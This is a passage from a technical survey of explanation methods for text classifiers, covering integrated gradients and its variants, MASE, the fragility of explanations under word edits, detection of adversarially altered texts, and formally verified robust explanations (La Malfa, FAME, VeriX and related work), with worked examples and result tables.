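| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 / 0.302 | 0.192 / 0.207 | 0.352 / 0.364 |
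| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 / 0.341 | 0.257 / 0.273 | 0.378 / 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.151 / 0.354 | 0.153 / 0.223 | 0.318 / 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 / 0.307 | 0.267 / 0.293 | 0.360 / 0.390 |

DIG beats IG in all nine rows with a padding baseline but loses to it in all nine with a mask baseline. Changing the baseline also helps IG more than bending the path did. Enguehard concludes that these results undermine the idea that the gaps between words matter much. They also weaken the results of Sinha Roy and Kundu, who compared their method with a mask baseline against DIG with a padding baseline. On all three datasets, their comprehensiveness scores for DistilBERT and BERT are lower than those in this table for plain IG with a mask baseline, although the two studies did not always use the same test texts.

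SIG has the highest score in every row with padding and in seven of nine with the mask token. But its path turns out to be unnecessary. Since only one word moves, completeness for that word reads

sum of SIG over the coordinates of word i = F(text) − F(text with word i masked)

The right-hand side can be computed without gradients, by masking each word in turn and recording the change in the score. This takes one run of the classifier per word and gives exactly the same numbers before rescaling, which does not change the ranking of words within a text. Enguehard reports that SIG, using 50 gradients per word, took about five days to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT.

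This also explains much of SIG's success. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction drops when the top words are removed, and SIG ranks words by how much the score drops when each one is removed. The main difference is that the test removes several words together. SIG's attributions also don't satisfy completeness for the text as a whole. In the earlier example, where the score is the smaller of 1 and 3, setting either word to zero lowers the score by 1, so SIG's unscaled attributions add up to 2, but the score is 1.

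Another weakness of tests that remove words is that the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided such tests because they could not tell whether a poor result came from the altered input, the model or the attribution method. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that the ranking of attribution methods changed considerably depending on whether words were, for instance, erased or masked. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) concludes that scores from repeated masking are generally unsuitable for comparing the interpretability of different models.

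### Which attributions survive a change of the vectors

An invertible linear change T of the word vectors can alter certified radii without altering any prediction, but it leaves summed IG attributions the same if the baseline changes along with the words. Let the new vectors be z = Tx and the new score be F′(z) = F(T⁻¹z). The straight path from Tb to Tx is the old path with T applied to every point. By the chain rule, if g is the old gradient at a point, the new gradient is (T⁻¹)ᵀg. The rate of change along the path is then

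(Tx − Tb) · (T⁻¹)ᵀg = (x − b)ᵀTᵀ(T⁻¹)ᵀg = (x − b) · g

This is unchanged at every point, so its integral is unchanged too. In a text with several words, the argument applies to each word separately. The length of the gradient can change, because ‖(T⁻¹)ᵀg‖ generally differs from ‖g‖ unless T only rotates or reflects the space.

Stretching the second axis tenfold moves "good" to (1.0, 2.0), and the matching score is F′ = x₁x₂/10. The attribution from a zero baseline is still 0.2, but the gradient changes from (0.2, 1.0), with length 1.02, to (0.2, 0.1), with length 0.22. A ranking of words by gradient length could therefore change, as could Shi and colleagues' ranking by certified radius.

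A word's total attribution is more stable than the attributions of its individual coordinates. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains that each coordinate keeps its attribution if the axes are only shifted or stretched, as in a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the baseline and model change to match. Rotating the axes mixes them and can change these attributions. If we rotate the original example by 45 degrees, the two coordinates of "good" receive 0.36 and −0.16 instead of 0.1 each. Their sum is still 0.2, so the word's total is meaningful even though the split between its coordinates is not.

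Linear changes to the embeddings don't affect attributions relative to a zero baseline, because T maps zero to zero, but shifts can. If we subtract (0.5, −0.2) from every vector and have the network add it back, the zero vector corresponds to the old point (0.5, −0.2), and the attribution of "good" relative to zero rises to 0.3. The mask and padding vectors are entries in the embedding table, so they shift with the word vectors, and attributions relative to them stay the same.

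DIG can change even under linear maps, because its nearest neighbours and its test of whether a coordinate lies in range depend on the axes. LIME avoids this because it removes words from the text and uses only the classifier's outputs. Two classifiers with identical outputs on all texts therefore get the same LIME explanation, apart from random variation in the samples. The embedding still affects LIME indirectly, by influencing what the classifier learns. SIG with a mask baseline is equally independent of the vectors' geometry.

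In *MASE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that deleting words can move a text far from the original in the embedding space. MASE instead multiplies each word's vector by a random factor close to 1, which changes the vector's length slightly but keeps its direction. It does this many times for the whole text and fits a linear model that predicts the change in the classifier's output from the factors. The linear model's weight for each word is that word's attribution.

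Scaling a vector and then applying T gives the same result as applying T and then scaling, so MASE's attributions also stay the same under linear changes. A shift can change them, because the direction of a vector depends on where zero is. In the example, multiplying "good" by c changes the score to 0.2c², which has a slope of 0.4 at c = 1. The table compares the methods, using (0.5, −0.2) as the mask vector.

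| Attribution of "good" | Original vectors | Second axis stretched tenfold | All vectors shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| IG or SIG, mask baseline | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MASE | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Yang, Luo and colleagues evaluated MASE by masking the ten words with the highest attributions and counting how many correctly classified texts became misclassified. For an LSTM on Reuters news items, the share was 73% with MASE, 15% with SHAP (a method based on game theory) and 12% with LIME. On IMDB reviews, SHAP did better than MASE, 90% to 82%. For BERT on IMDB, the shares were 32% for MASE, 17% for SHAP and 6% for LIME, barely above the 4% for random words. The BERT comparison with SHAP is unclear, because the paper states that its version of SHAP does not support BERT. LIME may have scored low because it used only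 1,000 variations, which is few for texts of 80 words.

### Small edits can change the explanation

An attribution that stays the same under every change of coordinates can still change when the wording does. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, searched for edits that leave RoBERTa's label the same but change its IG explanation enough that the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions falls below a threshold. They used 872 sentences from SST-2 and took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, replacing "gorgeous" with "resplendent", for example.

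| Edit | Words changed on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The misspellings replaced the word with the highest attribution, while the deletions removed those with the lowest. If RoBERTa no longer recognises "astounding" when it is misspelled "astoumding", its prediction has to depend on other words, and a faithful explanation should then change. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the attribution spreads to other words. The 86% therefore does not show that IG is wrong in those cases. Masking the newly highlighted words would show whether RoBERTa had started to depend on them.

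Synonyms are more troubling, because a reader would expect "gorgeous" and "resplendent" to play the same role. But words that are neighbours in the counter-fitted table need not be close in RoBERTa's embedding table. If their RoBERTa vectors were almost identical, the paths to them from the baseline would be too, and a smooth classifier would give both words almost the same attribution. Embeddings that pull synonyms together, such as those of Yang, Wang and He, should therefore stabilise explanations as well as predictions, but Atmakuri and colleagues tested only one ordinary model.

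### Detecting altered texts by masking words

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) uses instability to detect texts that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. GPS averages the classifier's final-layer vectors into a single vector for the text. It then ranks the words by importance, masks each of the top 20 in turn and measures how far the text's vector moves, as 1 − cosine similarity. A small recurrent network uses these distances and the importance scores to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

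With words ranked by gradient length, masking one moved the vector by an average of 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in unaltered ones. Tuck and Verma take this as a sign that the altered words are unusually sensitive. However, the ratio between altered and unaltered texts was nearly as high for randomly chosen words (1.88) as with this ranking (1.93), so the altered texts seem to be more sensitive throughout.

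Detection was still more accurate when words were ranked by gradient length than when they were chosen at random, averaging about 89% against 78% over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. The random version also gives all the selected words the same importance score, so the gain could come from choosing better words to mask or from the information in the scores. A detector trained on DeepWordBug, which changes individual characters, transferred poorly to BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words. Its F1 score fell from 0.943 to 0.649.

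The test set contained only alterations that had changed the label. The altered texts often lie just across the decision boundary, because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes. An unaltered text that is hard to classify may lie just as close to the boundary, and GPS could wrongly flag it as an attack.

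## Finding the words that guarantee a prediction

Integrated gradients scores each word, but the scores don't show which words would be enough to keep the prediction. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa and colleagues instead explain a prediction by finding a subset of the words that guarantees it. As long as these words stay the same, the others can take any value in their perturbation sets without changing the prediction. The same kind of verifier that certifies robustness proves this guarantee. Finding the subset takes many proofs because each candidate needs its own.

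### Robust and abductive explanations

Suppose a text has words w₁, …, wₗ with vectors x₁, …, xₗ, and B(wᵢ) is the perturbation set of word i. A subset E of the words is a robust explanation if

prediction(x′) = prediction(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the words in E and x′ᵢ in B(wᵢ) for all other words

The full text is always a robust explanation because no word in it can vary, so only shorter explanations are informative. La Malfa and colleagues give each word a positive weight and look for a robust explanation with the lowest total weight, which they call optimal. If all words have the same weight, an optimal explanation is a robust explanation with the fewest words. A text can have several optimal explanations.

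In an invented example, a linear classifier gives the text "a smart, warm triumph" a score of 1.0. The label is positive as long as the score stays above zero. The table shows how much each word can lower the score if its vector moves to the worst point in its perturbation set.

| Word | Largest drop in the score |
|---|---|
| 1. a | 0.05 |
| 2. smart | 0.30 |
| 3. warm | 0.30 |
| 4. triumph | 0.90 |

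If "triumph" stays fixed, the other three words can lower the score by at most 0.65, so "triumph" alone is a robust explanation. "Smart" and "warm" together are another, because the remaining words can lower the score by at most 0.95. Removing either word from this pair breaks the guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation minimal if no word can be dropped from it, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer words. The pair is minimal but not minimum. *VeriX* (2022) calls any minimal explanation "optimal", while La Malfa and colleagues reserve that word for explanations with the lowest cost overall.

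Abductive explanations, an older idea from logic-based work on explanations, offer the same guarantee but let the words outside the explanation vary without bound. In the example, any word with a nonzero weight could bring the score below zero if its vector moved far enough, so the explanation would have to include every such word. La Malfa and colleagues expect that unbounded changes in an embedding space would usually make the explanation the full text, so they limit each word's vector to a ball or a box.

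Even a bounded set can be too large. With balls of radius 0.1, the shortest robust explanation of the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" already contains all ten words. If the set is so small that the whole text has a certificate, the empty set of words is a robust explanation, and *VeriX* notes that only a larger radius would then give a meaningful one.

### The hitting-set algorithm

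A text of 25 words has more than 33 million subsets, too many to verify one by one. The hitting-set algorithm uses failed proofs to rule out most of them. When a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is a point in the perturbation set with a different label. Every robust explanation must contain at least one of the words that the counterexample changes, because otherwise the same counterexample would still be possible. The algorithm repeats three steps:

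- Choose the smallest set of words that includes at least one word from every counterexample found so far. This is called a minimum hitting set.
- Fix these words and ask the verifier whether any change to the others can alter the label.
- If the verifier finds a counterexample, record which words it changes and start again. If not, return the fixed words.

For "a smart, warm triumph", the algorithm starts with no fixed words. Suppose the first counterexample changes "smart" and "triumph", lowering the score by 1.2. Fixing either word would block it, so the algorithm tries "smart". The verifier then finds a counterexample that changes "warm" and "triumph", again lowering the score by 1.2. Only "triumph" appears in both counterexamples, so the algorithm fixes that word instead. The verifier finds no counterexample this time, and the search ends after three queries.

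If the minimum hitting set is robust, it is guaranteed to be the shortest robust explanation, because every robust explanation must include at least one word from each recorded counterexample, and the minimum hitting set is the smallest set of words that does. The same argument works when words have unequal weights, with total weight replacing length.

Counterexamples that change few words are the most useful, because one that changed all four words would show only that at least one of them must stay fixed. La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often failed to finish, so they added a search that generates many counterexamples at once and is designed to change few words in each.

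Their second algorithm instead looks for the largest set of words that can all vary together. The words left over are the explanation. The algorithm considers one word at a time and explores two branches, one where the word varies and one where it stays fixed. It abandons a branch when the remaining words can't improve on the best set so far. In the example, it would find that words 1, 2 and 3 can vary together, which again leaves "triumph" as the explanation.

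Neither algorithm is always faster. For "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the basic hitting-set algorithm took 115 seconds, the version with extra counterexamples took 10, and the second algorithm took 0.44. For a misspelled tweet, the basic version reached the two-hour time limit, the version with extra counterexamples took 159 seconds, and the second algorithm took 931.

The next table shows how the radius affects explanations computed with balls. La Malfa and colleagues report each result as a midpoint with a margin, such as 7.5 ± 2.5 words. The margins appear to be half the range, because that would put the upper end of the slowest entry at 7,099 seconds, just under the time limit. The ranges and longest times in the table assume this.

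| Radius | Words in the explanation | Hitting sets, longest time | Second algorithm, longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 to 10 | 127 s | 16 s |
| 0.05 | 1 to 10 | 675 s | 352 s |
| 0.1 | 5 to 10 | 7,099 s | 5,079 s |

At the smallest radius, at least one text needed no fixed words at all. At the largest, every text needed at least five.

The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that finding the smallest robust explanation for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This class contains problems with two nested searches. Here, one search looks for a subset of the inputs, and the other checks whether any possible change to the remaining inputs would alter the prediction. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems in this class are much harder than NP-complete ones. Even finding an explanation guaranteed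 to be within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest size, where n is the number of inputs, is as hard as any problem in the class. These results concern the worst case, so explaining individual texts can still be easy.

### Explanations of small sentiment classifiers

La Malfa and colleagues tested their method on 40 texts from each of three sentiment datasets: SST, IMDB and a collection of Twitter messages. Half the texts from each dataset were positive. The researchers deliberately included strongly worded texts and difficult ones, such as those with double negations, so the samples were not random. The classifiers were fully connected networks and CNNs with up to six layers and about 20,000 parameters. Their inputs were at most 100 words long, and their accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%.

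All the classifiers used task-trained embeddings with only five dimensions per word. La Malfa and colleagues chose this size as the best compromise between accuracy and the ability to prove guarantees. With 100 dimensions, a 25-word text would have given the verifier 2,500 inputs instead of 125, and in earlier measurements certified radii had shrunk as dimensions were added.

For most experiments they replaced the balls with boxes around a word and its k nearest neighbours, usually with k between 8 and 27. They found k, which counts actual words, easier to interpret and tune than a radius, and the proofs took less time.

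Most of the explanations were short and matched the predicted sentiment. Those of less accurate classifiers sometimes included words such as "film" and "and", which La Malfa and colleagues regard as a sign of the classifier's shortcomings. The perturbation sets could also be responsible, because a word enters the explanation if moving it within its box can weaken the prediction enough, and a neutral word with distant neighbours has a large box.

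An explanation can also help diagnose a mistake. A fully connected network with an accuracy of 82% labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the explanation that the network failed to recognise "not" and "dreadful" as a double negation and treated "not" as a negative signal. The explanation is more informative than a list of influential words because its words guarantee the wrong label while the others vary within their boxes.

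### Most anchors are not robust

Anchors, a popular method from 2018, also explains a prediction by a subset of the words, called an anchor, but estimates the anchor's reliability from random samples. It creates these samples by keeping the anchor's words and replacing others with suggestions from a language model. The anchor's precision is the share of samples for which the label stays the same. Its coverage is the probability that a random variation of the text contains all the anchor's words, so dropping a word from the anchor never lowers the coverage. A robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1 if the random replacements all come from the perturbation sets.

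La Malfa and colleagues computed anchors for their classifiers and used a verifier to check whether each anchor was a robust explanation. The boxes enclosed 15 neighbours per word for the fully connected networks and 25 for the CNNs.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy | Average precision of anchors | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 89% | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 82% | 0.975 | 7.5% |
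| CNN, SST | 89% | 0.995 | 0% |
| CNN, Twitter | 77% | 0.971 | 5.4% |

An explanation can have high precision without being robust, because a robust explanation allows no counterexamples. Suppose ten words can vary and each has 25 possible replacements. The text then has 26¹⁰ versions, or about 1.4 · 10¹⁴. If 0.4% of them change the label, a random sample gives a precision of about 0.996, but more than 500 billion versions are counterexamples.

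The two tests also cover different changes. Anchors uses whole words that a language model rates as plausible in the context, whereas a proof over a box can fail at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. La Malfa and colleagues do not report how many of their counterexamples were actual words, so the 0% for CNNs on SST doesn't mean that rewording the text could change the prediction for every anchor. They also acknowledge that Anchors was not designed to provide this guarantee.

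Anchors also performs poorly in this test on images. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that Anchors' explanations guaranteed the label for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The way word vectors fill their space is therefore not the only cause of the weakness.

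The algorithms can repair an anchor by keeping its words and searching for the smallest set of extra words that makes it robust. The repaired explanation keeps the original recognisable but may not be the shortest possible. For example, if the anchor for "a smart, warm triumph" is "smart", adding either "warm" or "triumph" makes it robust, but the result has two words when "triumph" alone would have been sufficient.

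### Excluding names to test for bias

Some words, such as the name of a film's director, should not affect a classifier's decision. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only these protected words, within their perturbation sets, can change the label. They test for this by searching for a robust explanation that contains none of the protected words. They give each protected word a penalty larger than the combined penalties of all the unprotected words, so that the search excludes it if possible. If the explanation with the lowest total penalty still contains a protected word, every robust explanation contains one, and the decision is biased by this definition.

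Detecting the bias takes only one query to the verifier. The query fixes every word except the names and checks whether the label can still change. If it can't, the fixed words are a robust explanation without names. If it can, no smaller set of those words will guarantee the label either. The full search is useful for finding the shortest explanation, but not for deciding whether bias exists.

La Malfa and colleagues report such a bias for "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", using balls of radius 0.05. The explanation could not exclude "Derrida", and it also included "whether", "or", "are", "enlightened", "by" and "any". They found another bias in a review that names the actress Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor, using boxes enclosing 375 neighbours of each word.

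Both findings depend on what the perturbation sets contain. A ball around "Derrida" may contain no other name, so the result shows only that the classifier is sensitive to small shifts of that vector. A box around a name and 375 neighbours may contain words with strong sentiment. If the label changes when "dull" replaces a director's name, the classifier may be behaving correctly. A perturbation set built from other names would test bias better, because the replacements would refer to different people without differing in sentiment. It would also cover names far apart in the embedding, which neighbour boxes can miss.

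### The guarantee depends on a word's neighbours

If the words in a robust explanation are kept fixed, the label stays the same as long as every other word remains within its perturbation set. Those other words may still matter, because the guarantee doesn't cover replacements from outside these sets. When the sets are built from nearest neighbours, the replacements covered depend on the embedding.

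Embeddings A and B from the three-word example show the effect. The text is the single word "good", and its perturbation set is the box around its vector and that of its nearest neighbour by L2 distance. In A the nearest neighbour is "bad", and the lowest score in the box is −0.15, so the only robust explanation is "good". In B the nearest neighbour is "great", and every point in the box scores at least 1.0, so the empty set is already a robust explanation. The two classifiers agree on the label of each word, and the explanation is shorter in B only because the perturbation set there doesn't include "bad".

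The two explanations agree when both embeddings allow the same replacements. If "great" is the only permitted replacement, the empty set is enough in A as well. If "bad" is also permitted, both explanations must include "good". A fixed list of replacements doesn't guarantee agreement in general, but it does ensure that both explanations cover the same changes in wording.

La Malfa and colleagues used embeddings trained on the task, and they consider closeness in such an embedding a good measure of similarity for that task. But if "wonderful" is missing from an explanation, the guarantee may cover only replacements such as "great" and "superb", not "awful". In a distributional embedding, a word's neighbours often include its antonyms, so leaving the word out makes the stronger claim that the remaining words would keep the label even if this one were replaced by its opposite. Such explanations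 would probably be longer, since replacing more of the words could change the label.

Which neighbours are better depends on the purpose. Replacements that share a context but not a sentiment help show which words carry a review's sentiment. Synonyms are the right replacements for testing whether wording matters when the meaning stays the same, and counter-fitted vectors or a thesaurus would be a better source of them than either kind of embedding. Task-trained neighbours fit neither purpose well, since they share a sentiment but need not be synonyms.

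The size of the perturbation set matters as much as its contents. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues increased the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 for a network that classifies handwritten digits, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels. For text, radii also aren't always comparable between embeddings, so the lengths of two explanations are weak evidence of which classifier depends on fewer words.

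La Malfa and colleagues varied the architecture and input length, but did not compare explanations across kinds of embedding. They found that a fully connected network and a CNN with almost the same accuracy could have explanations that only partly overlapped. They left richer embeddings to future work, suggesting that retrofitting, which adjusts vectors using lists of related words much as counter-fitting does, might help with harder tasks. *VeriX*, *FAME* and the two studies led by Bassan don't compare explanations across embeddings either. A suitable experiment would train classifiers on different embeddings and explain their predictions on the same texts, using the same list of replacements for every classifier.

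### Explanations for larger networks

More recent methods look for a minimal explanation rather than the smallest one. They start with every input fixed and free one at a time, leaving it free if the label is still guaranteed and returning it to the explanation otherwise. This takes one query per input, but the result depends on the order. In "a smart, warm triumph", freeing "triumph" first leads to the explanation "smart, warm", while freeing it last leads to "triumph". For handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues obtained explanations of 153 pixels on average when they tried freeing the least sensitive pixels first, and 231 when they followed the order of the image.

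They also reduced the computation each query needs by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns intervals that always contain the original network's outputs, so an explanation proven for it also holds for the original. If a proof fails, they restore some of the merged neurons and try again. The method cut average computation time by 41% for handwritten digits and 56% for traffic signs.

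FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many inputs at once. It uses linear bounds to calculate the most each input can reduce the classifier's margin, then frees inputs as long as the total reduction stays below the margin, as one can with the table of drops. Testing each input separately would not be enough, because "smart" and "triumph" can each vary alone without changing the label, but not together. In a deep network, the bounds are loose when many inputs vary, so FAME limits how many can change at once and recalculates the bounds after each round.

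For a CNN that recognises traffic signs, FAME's explanations contained 322 inputs on average and took 7.4 seconds to find, compared with 338 inputs and 185 seconds for VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX. But for a fully connected network on the same task, FAME's explanations were larger, with 333 inputs compared with 313. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained predictions of a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, on CIFAR-10, and believe these are the first formal explanations for such an architecture.

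The largest network in this group has about 17 million parameters and 230,000 ReLU units. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) sort the inputs into those that can vary safely, those for which the verifier found a counterexample, and those for which it ran out of time. They let the undecided inputs vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For images of handwritten digits, an average of 457 of the 784 pixels had to stay fixed. The verifier found a counterexample for 207 of these and timed out on the other 249 or so. Each image took about 74 minutes, while the standard procedure took four hours and found no counterexamples.

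These averages cover only three images, and the network had undergone certified training, which makes proofs easier. The division into groups would still be useful for text, because it would separate words that can provably change the label from words that remain only because the proof was inconclusive. De Palma and colleagues caution that discrete inputs such as text may need substantial changes to the method.

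Bassan, Elboher and colleagues included one small language test. They explained a classifier of medical queries from the benchmark by Casadio and colleagues, and the explanations had 6.67 inputs on average. Computing one took 0.66 seconds with their method and 0.71 without it. The inputs are coordinates of a sentence embedding, not words, so rotating the axes could change the explanation. Bassan and colleagues state that small changes in this space preserve the sentence's meaning, but the embedding gap is a reason to doubt that.

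To show that a subset of words guarantees a transformer's prediction, a proof would have to hold while most of the words vary at once. The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues can in principle check this. But these bounds were already loose with three layers and only one word varying, so the explanation would probably have to include nearly every word unless the perturbation sets were tiny.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the proofs by training a classifier to output an explanation along with its label. The training loss has three parts: one for the correct label, one for keeping that label when the words outside the explanation change, and one for the explanation's length. In their experiments with BERT on IMDB and SNLI, mask tokens replace the words outside the explanation. If the label stays the same, the chosen words are enough when the others are absent, but the label could still change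 under other replacements. Another version of the method searches for the most harmful changes within a ball, but failing to find a change that alters the label does not guarantee that none exists. Because the training changes the classifier, the method can't explain a model that is already in use.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves claims about parts of a transformer instead of subsets of the words. One task is to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani isolated a small circuit for this task in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and proved that it chooses correctly on all 128 possible inputs. The circuit's choice also stays the same when irrelevant parts of the input change. This resembles a robust explanation that fixes only the opening mark, except that the permitted changes come from a declared list of inputs and not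 from distances in an embedding.

Somani obtained the same guarantees for a model the size of GPT-2 small, on 1,280 prompts, but only after rebuilding it. He removed layer normalisation, replaced the softmax and the activation function with simpler ones, and replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short symbolic programs. The proofs apply to the rebuilt model on those prompts, not to the original. Somani also proved that the choice stays the same under small changes to a vector, but, as with WARP, this vector comes after the attention layers and is not a word vector.
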